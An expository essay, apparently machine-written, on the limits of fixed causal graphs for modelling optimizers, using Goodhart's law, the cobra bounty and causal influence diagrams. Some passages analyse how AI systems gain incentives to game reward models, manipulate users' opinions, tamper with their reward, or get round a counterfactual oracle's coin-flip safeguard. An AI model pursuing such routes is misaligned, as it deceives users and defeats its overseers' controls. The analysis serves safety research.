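# The limits of fixed causal graphs for modeling strong optimizers

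## Causal graphs of proxies and four ways an optimizer can make them wrong

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as the size of a reward or the number of snakes in a district, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when the first directly affects the second. Economists, epidemiologists and computer scientists draw these graphs to predict what will happen when somebody acts on a system. Statistics gathered while nobody interferes are not enough to make that prediction.

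Causal graphs are also a natural tool for thinking about proxies. People often cannot measure or reward their goal, so they try to raise a proxy, a measured quantity that tends to go along with the goal. For example, a school whose goal is for its pupils to learn might reward test scores. An optimizer is any person, institution or program that searches for actions that raise the proxy, and a route is a causal path by which such an action raises it. Someone with the right graph of goal and proxy can work out in advance which routes serve the goal and which raise only the proxy.

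A fixed causal graph is one whose author chose all its variables and arrows before the optimizer acted. A capable optimizer can change the system that the graph describes. A graph that was accurate when it was drawn may later give badly wrong answers because the optimizer has found a causal path that the graph doesn't include.

### Equations, arrows and interventions

Each causal graph is based on a structural causal model (SCM), which gives every variable an equation that sets its value from its direct causes and a noise term for everything else. In *The Causal Foundations of Structural Equation Modeling*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2011) uses the example y = βx + u, where x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. Pearl reads the equation as an assignment from right to left. The disease affects the symptom,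 but suppressing the symptom doesn't affect the disease, even though the equation can be solved algebraically for x. The function on the right is the mechanism of the variable on the left. The graph has an arrow from every variable that appears in a mechanism to the variable that the mechanism sets. These arrows show which variables matter, but not how much.

A gas grill serves as the standard illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). Three equations describe it:

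- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. Now somebody sets the flame to 1 another way, such as with kerosene and a match. This is an intervention, which means it sets a variable from outside the model. To find the result, we replace the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leave the other equations unchanged. The meat comes out rare and the gas level stays at 3. On the graph, the intervention removes the arrows into the flame but keeps the arrow out of it.

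A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant. A soft intervention replaces the variable's mechanism with a different one, as when a mechanic fits a valve that passes half as much gas. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) defines both so that the new mechanism can depend only on causes the old one already had, which means these interventions can delete arrows from the graph but not add them.

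The procedure works only if the other equations stay the same. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) adopts the convention that every function remains constant unless someone specifically alters it. This convention is very useful because one graph then yields predictions for each intervention and every combination of interventions. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) turns the convention into a claim about the world, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others.

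When we intervene in a causal model, the untouched mechanisms stay fixed by rule, but Beretta points out that their invariance in the real system is an assumption. In Beretta's medical counterexample, doctors use vaccination to eliminate a virus, the virus adapts to the vaccine, and a mechanism that no doctor touched changes. The assumption fails in systems that adapt to manipulation, including a population of people who have just learned that there is money to earn.

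### Why the missing arrows carry the predictions

The content of a causal graph lies mostly in its missing arrows. *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Pearl, 2012) calls a missing arrow a strong assumption, because it sets an effect to exactly zero, and a drawn arrow a weak one, because it assumes only that the effect is not zero. The paper's example is a model of four variables in which every variable affects every other and all the noise terms may be correlated. Such a model can hardly be false, but it predicts nothing until some arrows are removed. It represents "near total ignorance about the data-generating process", and no amount of data would let anyone estimate even one of its coefficients.

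Only some of these deletions can be checked against data. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) includes a graph of three variables in which Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. The graph's most important assumption is that nothing except Z affects both X and Y. Because every pair of variables has an arrow between them, the graph has no testable implications, and the estimate of X's effect on Y depends on the judgment of whoever drew it.

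Variables can be missing too. The flame on the grill depends on oxygen, which appears in none of the three equations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modelers usually assume that whatever they leave out stays fixed at a value that makes the equations hold. This is sensible for a grill in a garden, until somebody near the grill has both the means and a reason to change the oxygen level.

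### Causal Goodhart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The term "Goodhart's law" now covers almost any failure of a proxy that is being optimized. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures by cause. They define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse. This can happen because selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score (regressional), because extreme scores occur in conditions where the old relationship no longer holds (extremal), or because another agent with different aims interferes (adversarial).

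Manheim and Garrabrant's remaining category is causal Goodhart, in which the regulator's own action breaks the relationship. In their example, a planner uses a model of wind speed to site windmills, but enough windmills in one area slow the wind, and the model no longer fits. They distinguish three cases by which node the regulator acts on.

In shared cause intervention, the regulator sets some variable X that affects both the goal and the proxy. Suppose pupils sit two tests whose scores are correlated, and a teacher drills them all in general test-taking skills. Differences in those skills were one reason the same pupils did well on both tests. Once every pupil has the skills, the remaining correlation comes from other factors and is probably weaker. The pupils may be better off, but one score is now a less useful guide to the other.

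In intermediary intervention, the goal affects the proxy through an intermediate variable X, and the optimizer sets X directly. Suppose a hospital wants its patients treated well and tracks this by counting the complaint forms that badly treated patients fill in. Here X is the filling in of forms, and a manager can set it by taking the forms away. The count then falls, but patients are no better off, and the count is now independent of how well they are treated.

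Metric manipulation is the bluntest case. The regulator sets the proxy itself, like a teacher who changes the grades in the register.

A similar case occurs in machine learning. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second program, the reward model, learns to estimate which responses people prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that score well with it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws the resulting failure as a graph. An arrow runs from the response to surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone, and another runs from those features to the reward model's estimate. No directed path leads from the response to what people really prefer, so training raises the estimate without changing the preference. The graph makes more sense as a picture of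 only the path that training exploits, because taken literally it implies that no change to a response could please anyone more.

In all three of Manheim and Garrabrant's cases, someone who had the right graph could have computed the failure beforehand by cutting the arrows into the node the regulator acts on and checking whether the goal lies downstream of it. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that causal Goodhart requires no uncertainty and no incorrect understanding of the relationships. By contrast, Manheim's companion post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calls causal Goodhart always a mistake of understanding. The post also separates a regulator who has the wrong graph from one whose action changes the causal structure, and considers the latter much more worrying. Its example of the latter is a campaign to kill birds that eat crops, which goes wrong because the birds also eat other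 pests. But the birds were already eating those pests, so the planners had left out an existing arrow, and the example fits the wrong-graph case better. The distinction is still sound and important, because a more careful drawing fixes an omission, but it is much less clear what would fix a structure that arises only because somebody acted.

More recent work also starts from given causal structures. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that a program that learns on a causal structure without taking account of it will make the proxy diverge from the goal. They distinguish classic confounding, a new structure that they call mirror confounding, and a cascading structure. Each consists of a goal, a proxy, the variables on which the program learns and, in some cases, hidden variables. Every variable, including any hidden one, has its place in the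 structure from the outset.

### The cobra effect

Manheim and Garrabrant describe one further pattern, the normal cobra effect, that is harder to fit into a graph drawn beforehand. A regulator pays an agent according to the proxy, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the proxy. The agent then finds a cause of the proxy that was "unobserved or constant" in the structure the regulator had considered, and changes its value. They count this as a form of causal Goodhart by metric manipulation, which is a fair description of the outcome, since the proxy moves and the goal does not. But the regulator is in a different position than when a teacher alters grades, which are on everybody's graph, because the agent here changes a node that is on nobody's graph.

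An unobserved cause of the proxy leaves traces in the data only if it has varied. When it varies, the proxy will sometimes move while the goal does not, and a careful analyst may wonder why.

The name comes from a story about colonial India. The authorities offer a reward for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to collect it. When the authorities find out and stop paying, the breeders release their snakes. A small model with invented numbers shows how each step makes the graph wrong.

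Suppose there are 10,000 wild cobras and the authorities pay a bounty of 3 for each dead one. Killing K wild cobras costs the hunters K²/1000 in total, because the easy snakes go first. The cost of one more snake is then K/500. Hunters stop when this reaches the bounty, which happens at K = 1,500. They earn 4,500, spend 2,250 and leave 8,500 cobras in the wild. Officials who compare the deliveries with a count of the wild population find that every delivery goes with one cobra fewer, and they write down a model of three variables:

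- deliveries = 500 × bounty
- wild cobras = 10,000 − deliveries

Its graph runs from bounty to deliveries to wild cobras. The goal is a small wild population, and the proxy is deliveries. At this stage the model fits perfectly.

Then some people start to farm cobras. A farmed snake costs 1 to raise and brings in 3, and the farms have room for 5,000. Hunting a wild cobra still pays for anyone who can do it for less than 3, so the hunters carry on as before. Deliveries rise to 6,500. The officials' graph predicts 3,500 wild cobras and there are 8,500. The authorities have paid out 19,500 to be rid of 1,500 wild snakes, or 13 apiece. When they discover this and end the bounty, the next 5,000 snakes in the farms are worth nothing, the farmers release them, and the wild population reaches 13,500. (The model ignores births in the wild.)

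| Stage | Total deliveries | Wild cobras predicted by the graph | Actual wild cobras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting only | 1,500 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Hunting and farming | 6,500 | 3,500 | 8,500 |
| Bounty ended, farmed snakes released | 6,500 | 3,500 | 13,500 |

The story is doubtful as history. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls it apocryphal and notes how little evidence supports it. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, traces it to an 1873 newspaper report on a snake bounty in Madras, which mentioned an allegation of breeding but discounted it. The society found no prosecution and no contemporary record of a breeding operation. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" only in 2001. In 1877 the government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because this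 would "put a premium on breeding them". Ten years later the Bombay Natural History Society advised the same government that breeding snakes for the reward was highly improbable. Contrary to the usual moral, these officials had considered in advance that people might breed snakes for the reward, and as far as anyone can tell, nobody did.

### Four structural changes

A structural change is a change in the world that makes the graph itself wrong, rather than just changing the value of a variable in it. The bounty story contains three of the four kinds that matter here, and one more step by the officials would add the fourth.

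The simplest of the four ways is to introduce a new variable. The equation for deliveries should be 500 × bounty + farmed snakes. The number of farmed snakes had been zero on every day for which the officials had figures, so no analysis of those figures could have shown that it belonged in the equation. Like oxygen in the grill example, it could be left out while it stayed constant, but the bounty gave people a reason to change it.

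An optimizer can create an effect that requires a new arrow between two variables already on the graph. The officials drew no arrow directly from the bounty to the wild population, so their graph implies that the bounty affects wild cobras only through deliveries. This is refuted when the bounty ends, because the wild population rises by 5,000 while total deliveries stay at 6,500. Whether such an effect counts as direct depends on which variables are on the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about direct causes in general. If the graph included the farms, the effect would pass through them.

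When a mechanism is altered, the variables and arrows stay the same but the function changes. With the farms full, 5,000 of the deliveries don't affect the wild population, so the officials' second equation should be wild cobras = 15,000 − deliveries. Nobody intervened on that equation; the officials set the bounty and assumed that, because mechanisms are independent, the rest of the model would stay the same.

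The last kind is a new feedback loop, which would appear if officials began to raise the bounty because wild cobras remained numerous. A single new arrow can create a loop, as when *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) adds an arrow from an effect back to its cause in a graph that had no loops.

These categories overlap because each describes how a particular graph fails, and the same event can make two graphs fail in different ways. An analyst who adds a node for the farms would classify them as a new variable, while one who keeps the original three nodes would classify them as an altered mechanism.

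Formal definitions of intervention differ in how many of these changes they can express. Beretta's covers altered mechanisms and deleted arrows. *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions* (2021) separates parametric interventions, which change the numbers in a mechanism, from structural ones, which also change the arrows. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) counts any change of mechanisms and arrows as an intervention so long as the set of variables stays the same, which rules out the farms. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) also includes adding a new variable with its incoming and outgoing arrows. An analyst who has heard about the farms can therefore represent them in a standard way. How an analyst who has not heard about them can make predictions is still an open problem.

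People who work with these models disagree about how serious that problem is. The most conservative view is that the officials drew too small a graph and should have included farms from the start, with a switch set to "off". Others would give each mechanism its own node, so that the graph can show the bounty affecting how deliveries come about. To handle feedback, some allow loops in the graph and solve the equations together, while others see a loop as a side effect of leaving time out and remove it by putting time back. A more radical view is that the variables themselves can change, which makes the list of things to measure provisional. The most skeptical view is that no graph drawn in advance can list every route a strong optimizer might find. The choice between these views depends largely on how optimizers have departed from their designers' models, and on whether anyone can guarantee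 good behavior without a list of every route.

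## The view that a larger fixed graph is enough

On the most conservative view, the bounty story is not an argument against fixed graphs, because a graph that included the farms would have been accurate before the farming began, while it continued, and after the bounty ended.

Mateusz states this view clearly in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post from the AI safety think tank Convergence Analysis. He traces every Goodhart failure to a mistake about the causal relationships among three variables: the one somebody acts on, the target they care about, and the measurement they use to track the target. On this view, anyone who knew all the relevant facts about these relationships could in principle work out the best action, so only ignorance and limited computation can cause these failures.

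Mateusz argues that, strictly speaking, "there is no way to change a causal diagram by intervening on its nodes", so an optimizer whose own action seems to break the graph is not a counterexample to this view. If a relationship seems to change, it depended all along on a variable that the diagram left out.

The first part of this reply is true by definition, because the post treats an intervention as fixing the value of one or more nodes, which leaves every other equation unchanged. A footnote mentions that an intervention might also add new dependencies, but Mateusz sets that possibility aside. The second part is a claim about the world, that whenever a mechanism changes, something caused the change, and a modeler can add that cause to the graph as another variable.

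### Nine ways to have the wrong graph

Mateusz sorts failures by which part of the diagram is wrong and how it came to be wrong. The mistake can be in the structure (which variables and arrows it has), a function (a variable's mechanism) or the randomness (the distributions of the noise terms).

In a learning failure, the diagram was already wrong when the modeler learned it. In a transfer failure, it was right at the time, but the world changed before the modeler acted. In a non-interference failure, it would still have been right if the modeler had done nothing, but the action also had effects through what Mateusz calls "invisible side channels". Some invented additions to the cobra story illustrate all nine combinations:

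| | Learning failure | Transfer failure | Non-interference failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Some deliveries have always come from the next district | A new railway starts to bring in snakes from elsewhere | The bounty leads people to farm snakes |
| Function | Officials misread their figures and expect 600 deliveries per unit of bounty, not 500 | Wages rise in other jobs, so the same bounty attracts fewer hunters | Hunters spend their earnings on better traps, so the same bounty yields more snakes |
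| Randomness | Officials underestimate how often floods ruin the hunting | Floods become more frequent | The bounty attracts amateurs, whose catch varies more |

The post's real-world examples are mostly learning failures. Medical researchers tried to develop drugs against amyloid plaques, which they suspected of contributing to Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom. Doctors advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, but this had the opposite of the intended effect. Better data could have corrected both mistakes. In a non-interference failure, however, data gathered before the action can fit the diagram perfectly.

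The columns also overlap. Mateusz counts adversarial Goodhart, in which other agents exploit the proxy, as a change in the environment between learning and intervention. That would make the farms a transfer failure. They are also a non-interference failure, because the farmers were responding to the officials' own bounty.

### How a change of structure becomes a change of value

The officials' original model had two equations. A larger model has five:

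- hunted snakes = 500 × bounty
- farmed snakes = 5,000 × farming
- deliveries = hunted snakes + farmed snakes
- released snakes = 5,000 × farming × ended
- wild cobras = 10,000 − hunted snakes + released snakes

Here "farming" is 1 if people farm snakes and 0 if they don't, "ended" is 1 once the authorities stop paying, and "bounty" is the amount they paid until then. With a bounty of 3, the model gives 8,500 wild cobras before and during the farming, and 13,500 after the release. These match the actual figures. The equations stay the same throughout, and the model includes farming from the start, with a value of 0 until it begins.

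The variable "farming" works as a switch, and the same method works in general. Suppose that Y = f(X) until some event and Y = g(X, W) afterward. We can add a switch S and write a single equation in which Y equals f(X) when S is 0 and g(X, W) when S is 1. The graph then has permanent arrows into Y from X, W and S, but the arrow from W has no effect while S is 0. The switch handles new arrows and altered mechanisms, and a new variable can be treated as one that was always in the graph but whose value had never changed before. A new feedback loop also requires a separate copy of each variable for each year, so that this year's count of cobras affects next year's bounty.

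The officials also have to model what turns the switch on. Farming was profitable from the start, since the bounty was 3 and a farmed snake costs 1 to raise, but at first nobody farmed. The officials therefore need another variable for whether anyone has had the idea, and perhaps another for what gives people ideas. Every causal model, with or without a switch, stops somewhere and takes its outermost variables as given.

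Computer scientists use the term context-specific independence when they study arrows that switch off. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, point out that some variables are independent only when certain others take particular values, and that the plain graph cannot show this. *Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) gives an example in which a variable E has arrows from A, B and C. When A = 1, B and C make no difference to E, so their arrows are in effect switched off. This can also make E independent of variables elsewhere in the graph.

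Switches make a graph harder to reason with. According to *Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting* (2021), checking an ordinary independence takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but checking an arbitrary context-specific independence is coNP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method can check context-specific independences quickly in every case.

The construction is common in current research on agents. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) models an environment as a collection of causal graphs. The environment's current state determines which graph is active. The active graph can change, but the paper assumes that the collection is fixed. To learn the collection, an agent has to identify the hidden conditions and the graph that goes with each.

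Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024), in *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, doubt that switches are always enough. They consider an agent A who follows another agent B. B's position affects A's position only because of A's policy, so the arrow would vanish if A decided to stand still. They accept that an outside variable can sometimes represent such a change, but they argue that the internal dynamics of other systems move them from one pattern of behavior to another, with no outside variable conditioning the equations. In their example of such a system, however, the equations are the same in both patterns, so a defender of fixed graphs can reply that it needs no switch.

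### The limiting case of a graph of physical states

At its extreme, this view leads to a graph of physics. Such a graph divides a district into cells a millimeter wide and time into very short steps, with a variable for each cell's physical state at each step. The mechanism for each variable takes the states of that cell and its neighbors one step earlier, plus noise for whatever physics leaves to chance. If the laws of physics are local and never change, no optimizer can add a variable or an arrow to this graph, because the optimizer is itself a pattern in the cells, and a cobra farm is just an unusual set of values for existing variables.

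This is a good argument that an adequate fixed graph exists, but nobody could use that graph. A single cubic meter contains a billion cells at every step, and no node represents "wild cobras" or anything else the officials care about. The graph also rules out very little, because its missing arrows exclude only effects that would have to travel too fast. If influence spreads by one cell per step, a decision can affect every cell within a meter of it after 1,000 steps.

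### What a smaller graph buys

Graphs of a manageable size are useful because they leave out most arrows. Causal influence diagrams (CIDs) rely on this to study incentives. A CID is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for its utility, which is what the agent maximizes. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, explains that such a diagram is often enough to infer important facts about an agent's incentives, even when nobody knows the equations relating its variables.

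Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask when an agent would use its decision to control some variable X. Let X_d be the value that X would take under a decision d. Now give X that value while the agent otherwise follows an optimal policy, so that d affects utility only by way of X. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, this changes expected utility given what the agent has observed:

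E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

They prove that a CID with a single decision admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. "Admits" means that at least one set of equations that fits the graph produces the incentive. The path is necessary because X_d is the same as X if no path leads from the decision to X, and changing X does not affect utility if no path leads from X to utility. To show that the path is sufficient, they take a graph that has it and choose equations in which each variable on the path copies the one before.

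The path has to start at the decision because an agent may want things it has no means of bringing about. An earlier definition did not account for this. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) notes that, under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to intervene on its opponent's immediate resignation.

Villagers who respond to the snake bounty decide how to spend their working time, and their utility is profit. On the officials' graph, work affects profit directly through its costs. It also affects deliveries, which affect both profit and the number of wild cobras. The criterion allows an incentive to control deliveries but rules out an incentive to control the wild population, because no arrow leads from wild cobras to profit. This looks harmless, since on this graph every delivery means one fewer wild cobra.

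When the graph includes the farms, work affects hunted snakes and farmed snakes separately. Both affect deliveries, but only hunted snakes affect the wild population. A path now runs from work through farmed snakes and deliveries to profit, so the criterion admits an incentive to control the number of farmed snakes. An official could spot this path before paying any bounties and use the equations to find a remedy. Farming a snake costs 1, so nobody would do it for a bounty of 0.9. Hunters would still kill 450 wild cobras, and the authorities would pay 405 in total, or 0.9 per wild snake, compared with 13 when the farms were running.

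The same method has been useful in AI safety. When a recommender system chooses posts to maximize clicks, the graph has a path from the posts through the user's opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to manipulate those opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. This removes the path and the incentive but not the arrow from posts to opinions, as a commenter warned in the discussion of *counterfactual control incentives*, so the system can still change people's minds as a side effect.

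Another example is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that rewards it. Everitt and colleagues model one form of this by adding a node for the agent's reward function at each time step. An ordinary model would treat the reward function as a constant, much as the officials treated the absence of farms. Once it is a variable, the graph shows the path by which the agent could benefit from changing it. Other researchers had already proposed several solutions without any formal causal analysis, and Everitt and colleagues found that these work by cutting links on such paths.

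### The limitations that the authors report

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, who developed CIDs, notes that an analyst must already know the diagram. It also calls graphical models "not ideal for modeling structural changes", such as when the outcome at one node determines the structure of another part of the graph. It describes decision trees and game trees as more flexible in those cases. A tree has a separate branch for each way that events can unfold, so different branches can have different structures, but ten yes-or-no events in sequence can produce 1,024 endpoints. The 2021 paper repeats both concerns and adds that designers of an AI system often know many of the causal relationships because those relationships follow from the design.

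Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, acknowledges that a fixed graph may be unable to describe the world at all, and likewise suggests trees for such cases. The graphical criteria can prove that an incentive is absent, but they can't prove that it is present or measure its strength. In the villagers example, the path through the farms is still on the graph with a bounty of 0.9, although nobody would farm. With a bounty of 3, farmers make a profit of 10,000 and hunters make 2,250, but the two paths look equally important on the graph.

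Carey also shows that whether the criterion admits an incentive can depend on how the analyst draws the agent. A Q-learner is a program that learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole program as the agent and reward as its utility, the future state of the environment lies on the path to utility, and the criterion admits an incentive to control that state. If we instead treat only the step that picks the action as the agent, its utility is the estimate, the future state is off the path, and the criterion no longer admits that incentive. The program does the same thing in both cases. This is a difficulty for the view that a larger graph is enough, because the two diagrams can give different results even when neither leaves anything out.

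### Objections and replies

The officials' larger model was easy to write because we already knew about the farms. Somebody has to think of a variable before adding it to a graph, and a strong optimizer may find it first. Defenders can reply that any method of prediction has this problem, and that people often anticipate such strategies, as the government of Bombay did with snake breeding.

They can also point out that a small graph gives clues about where to look. The 2019 paper uses a broader criterion than the later one. It picks out the variables an agent would gain from controlling, whether or not the agent has any way to control them. This breadth was a defect for the chess program, but it is an advantage when the agent may find routes that the modeler has missed. On the villagers' original graph, the broader criterion picks out deliveries and the bounty, because the villagers would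 gain from any way to produce deliveries more cheaply or to raise the bounty. Officials who acted on this result would watch for both fraud and bribery, even if they had never heard of snake farming.

Everitt and colleagues recommend a similar caution when a model only approximates reality. A designer's diagram may place a video game's code out of the player's reach, but someone has shown that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. A designer using the broader criterion would flag the reward in such a game as worth protecting. But the criterion covers only the variables that somebody has drawn, and it doesn't show how a new route would affect the goal. The officials would know to look for a cheaper source of deliveries, but not that ending the bounty could add 5,000 cobras to the wild.

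Even a modeler who thinks of the right variable can't learn its effects from data if it has never varied. Suppose the officials write wild cobras = 10,000 − deliveries + c × farmed snakes. While the number of farmed snakes is 0, every value of c fits the data equally well. Once 5,000 of the 6,500 deliveries come from farms, the model predicts 3,500 wild cobras if c is 0, 8,500 if c is 1 and 13,500 if c is 2.

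Common sense settles this case, because a farmed snake was never part of the wild population, and so c should be 1 unless snakes escape. When common sense can't settle a case, the officials could experiment with a small farm. The view doesn't rule this out, since Mateusz's post considers only learning from observation and leaves active learning to later work. But experiments on one variable at a time can mislead. Willig and colleagues mention a door with two locks, where opening either lock alone has no effect, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations of settings, and turning on one at a time covers only ten of them.

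A cautious modeler might instead draw every arrow that could exist. Ten variables in a fixed causal order allow 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 arrows. If the decision comes first and utility comes last, all eight variables in between lie on a path from one to the other, so the criterion can't rule out an incentive on any of them. Giving each arrow its own switch doesn't help by itself, since 45 switches have about 35 trillion combinations of settings.

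The best reply is to draw the arrows and state which switches are off. Designers can sometimes turn a switch off deliberately. Everitt and colleagues analyze a question-answering system that earns a reward when its answer proves correct. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true, so the system has an incentive to use its answers to influence the world. Stuart Armstrong's proposed solution, the counterfactual oracle, is to flip a coin after each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer, but the reward is 0. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with the truth.

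A plain graph of this arrangement has an arrow from the answer to the world and one from the world to the reward, so the criterion would allow for an incentive to influence the world. But the coin always switches off one of the two arrows, so the incentive and the ability to act on it never occur together. Adding the coin and its effects to the graph supports a guarantee that the plain graph cannot.

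That guarantee still depends on an arrow being absent from the graph, because it assumes that the system can't influence the coin or get anyone to read its answer on tails. If the system could do either, both arrows might be active at once. Adding a switch replaces the assumption that a causal route doesn't exist with the assumption that the optimizer can't influence the switch.

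## The view that changes of mechanism belong inside the model

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized how governments used statistical models to compare policies. The models consisted of equations fitted to past data, such as one relating firms' investment to the tax rate. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists changed the policy variable and left the equations unchanged. Lucas objected that many of those equations describe people's decision rules. People choose rules that suit the current policy, so when the policy changes they choose different rules, and equations fitted under the old policy fail.

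In the snake bounty example, the officials' first equation, deliveries = 500 × bounty, is the hunters' decision rule, though it looks like a fact about snakes. Hunters stop when the next cobra would cost more to catch than it earns them. If the officials keep the bounty at 3 but tax a third of it, hunters keep 2 per snake and stop at 1,000, while the fitted equation still predicts 1,500. The remedy economists drew from Lucas was to model whatever stays the same when policy changes, here the cost of catching snakes and the wish for profit, and to derive the decision rule from that.

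The effect has been harder to find in data than the argument suggests. Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature in 1995 and found almost no evidence that the critique mattered in practice. In 2001 Jesper Lindé argued that the usual statistical test was too weak, because it often failed to detect the effect in simulated data from an economy where the critique held. Glenn Rudebusch suggested in 2005 that past shifts in monetary policy had been too small to change the fitted relationships noticeably. Fitted relationships may therefore survive moderate policy changes, which gives some support to using a fixed graph. These studies give little guidance about large changes, or about optimizers that adapt much faster than households and firms.

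Lucas's argument conflicts with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, since one mechanism (the hunters' rule) changes because another (the payment rule) has changed. This leads to the view that a causal model should represent its own mechanisms and whatever changes them.

### Mechanisms as variables

A soft intervention lets a modeler replace one mechanism with another, but the reason for the replacement lies outside the model. The modeler can bring that reason into the model by adding a mechanism variable, a node whose value is the mechanism of another variable, with an arrow from the node to that variable. Statisticians already used such nodes, which they called regime indicators or parameter variables.

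An on-off switch selects between mechanisms that the modeler has thought of, but a mechanism variable can range over every function of the direct causes of the variable it governs. For a yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no causes, there are 16 such functions, not counting those that involve chance. The modeler doesn't need to foresee which one will apply, but does need to know the direct causes.

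In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) also draw arrows between mechanism variables. Their mechanized SCM contains ordinary variables and mechanism variables, and each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism variable among its direct causes. An arrow from one mechanism variable to another means that a change in the first mechanism changes the second.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A mouse that chooses right can succeed by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

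0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of success is 0.3, so it should go right. Suppose somebody changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. The two chances of success swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

The ordinary graph runs from choice to position to utility both before and after the change. It has no arrow from the cheese to the choice, because the mouse can't see where the cheese is on any trial. The mechanized graph shows why the behavior changes. The location of the cheese is part of the mechanism for utility, and an arrow leads from that mechanism to the mouse's decision rule. Another arrow leads from the mechanism for position to the decision rule, since the mouse would also change direction if its chance of slipping rose to 0.75.

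Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would carry on as before if somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room. But the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, the process that trains a program by reinforcement learning adapts to changes in the environment, while the finished program usually does not.

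The same approach works for the bounty. Suppose villagers hunt or farm according to what is most profitable. Their decision rule is then to hunt 500 snakes per unit of bounty and to fill the farms whenever the bounty is above 1. At bounties of 3 and 0.9 this gives the same figures as before, but the officials no longer need a separate switch for farming, because the decision to farm follows from what the villagers want.

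This depends on an assumption about how people choose, and that assumption was false in the early days of the bounty, when nobody farmed even though it would have been profitable. The officials also still have to list farming among the villagers' options.

### Who knows about the change, and when

Mechanized SCMs are a variant of causal games, which *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) developed for situations with several agents. A causal game is a causal graph with decisions and utilities for each agent. The effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents can still adapt to it. If it happens before they choose their policies, we change the game and then work out what the agents do. If it happens afterward, we do these steps in the reverse order.

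In the mouse example, if the cheese moves before the mouse settles on a rule, the mouse switches to going left and still succeeds with probability 0.7. If the cheese moves afterward, the mouse keeps going right and succeeds with probability only 0.3.

With two agents, the gap can be less clear-cut. Hammond and colleagues use a game in which a worker, equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to hire the worker, knowing only whether the worker went. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

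Suppose a new law sends every worker to university. If the firm knows this before it chooses its rule, it expects 0.5 from hiring a graduate and −0.5 from rejecting one, so it hires every graduate. The worker gets 5 minus an average cost of 1.5, or 3.5.

Now suppose the law takes effect after both sides have settled into an equilibrium where no worker studies and the firm hires everyone without a degree. The firm never meets a graduate in this equilibrium, so its rule for graduates doesn't affect its payoff. If it would hire a graduate with probability q, the worker's average payoff under the law is 5q − 1.5, which could be anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

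Each side's best rule depends on the other's, which creates a loop between two mechanism variables, so the modeler must solve for both rules together. Because the game has other equilibria too, Hammond and colleagues let a question have a set of answers.

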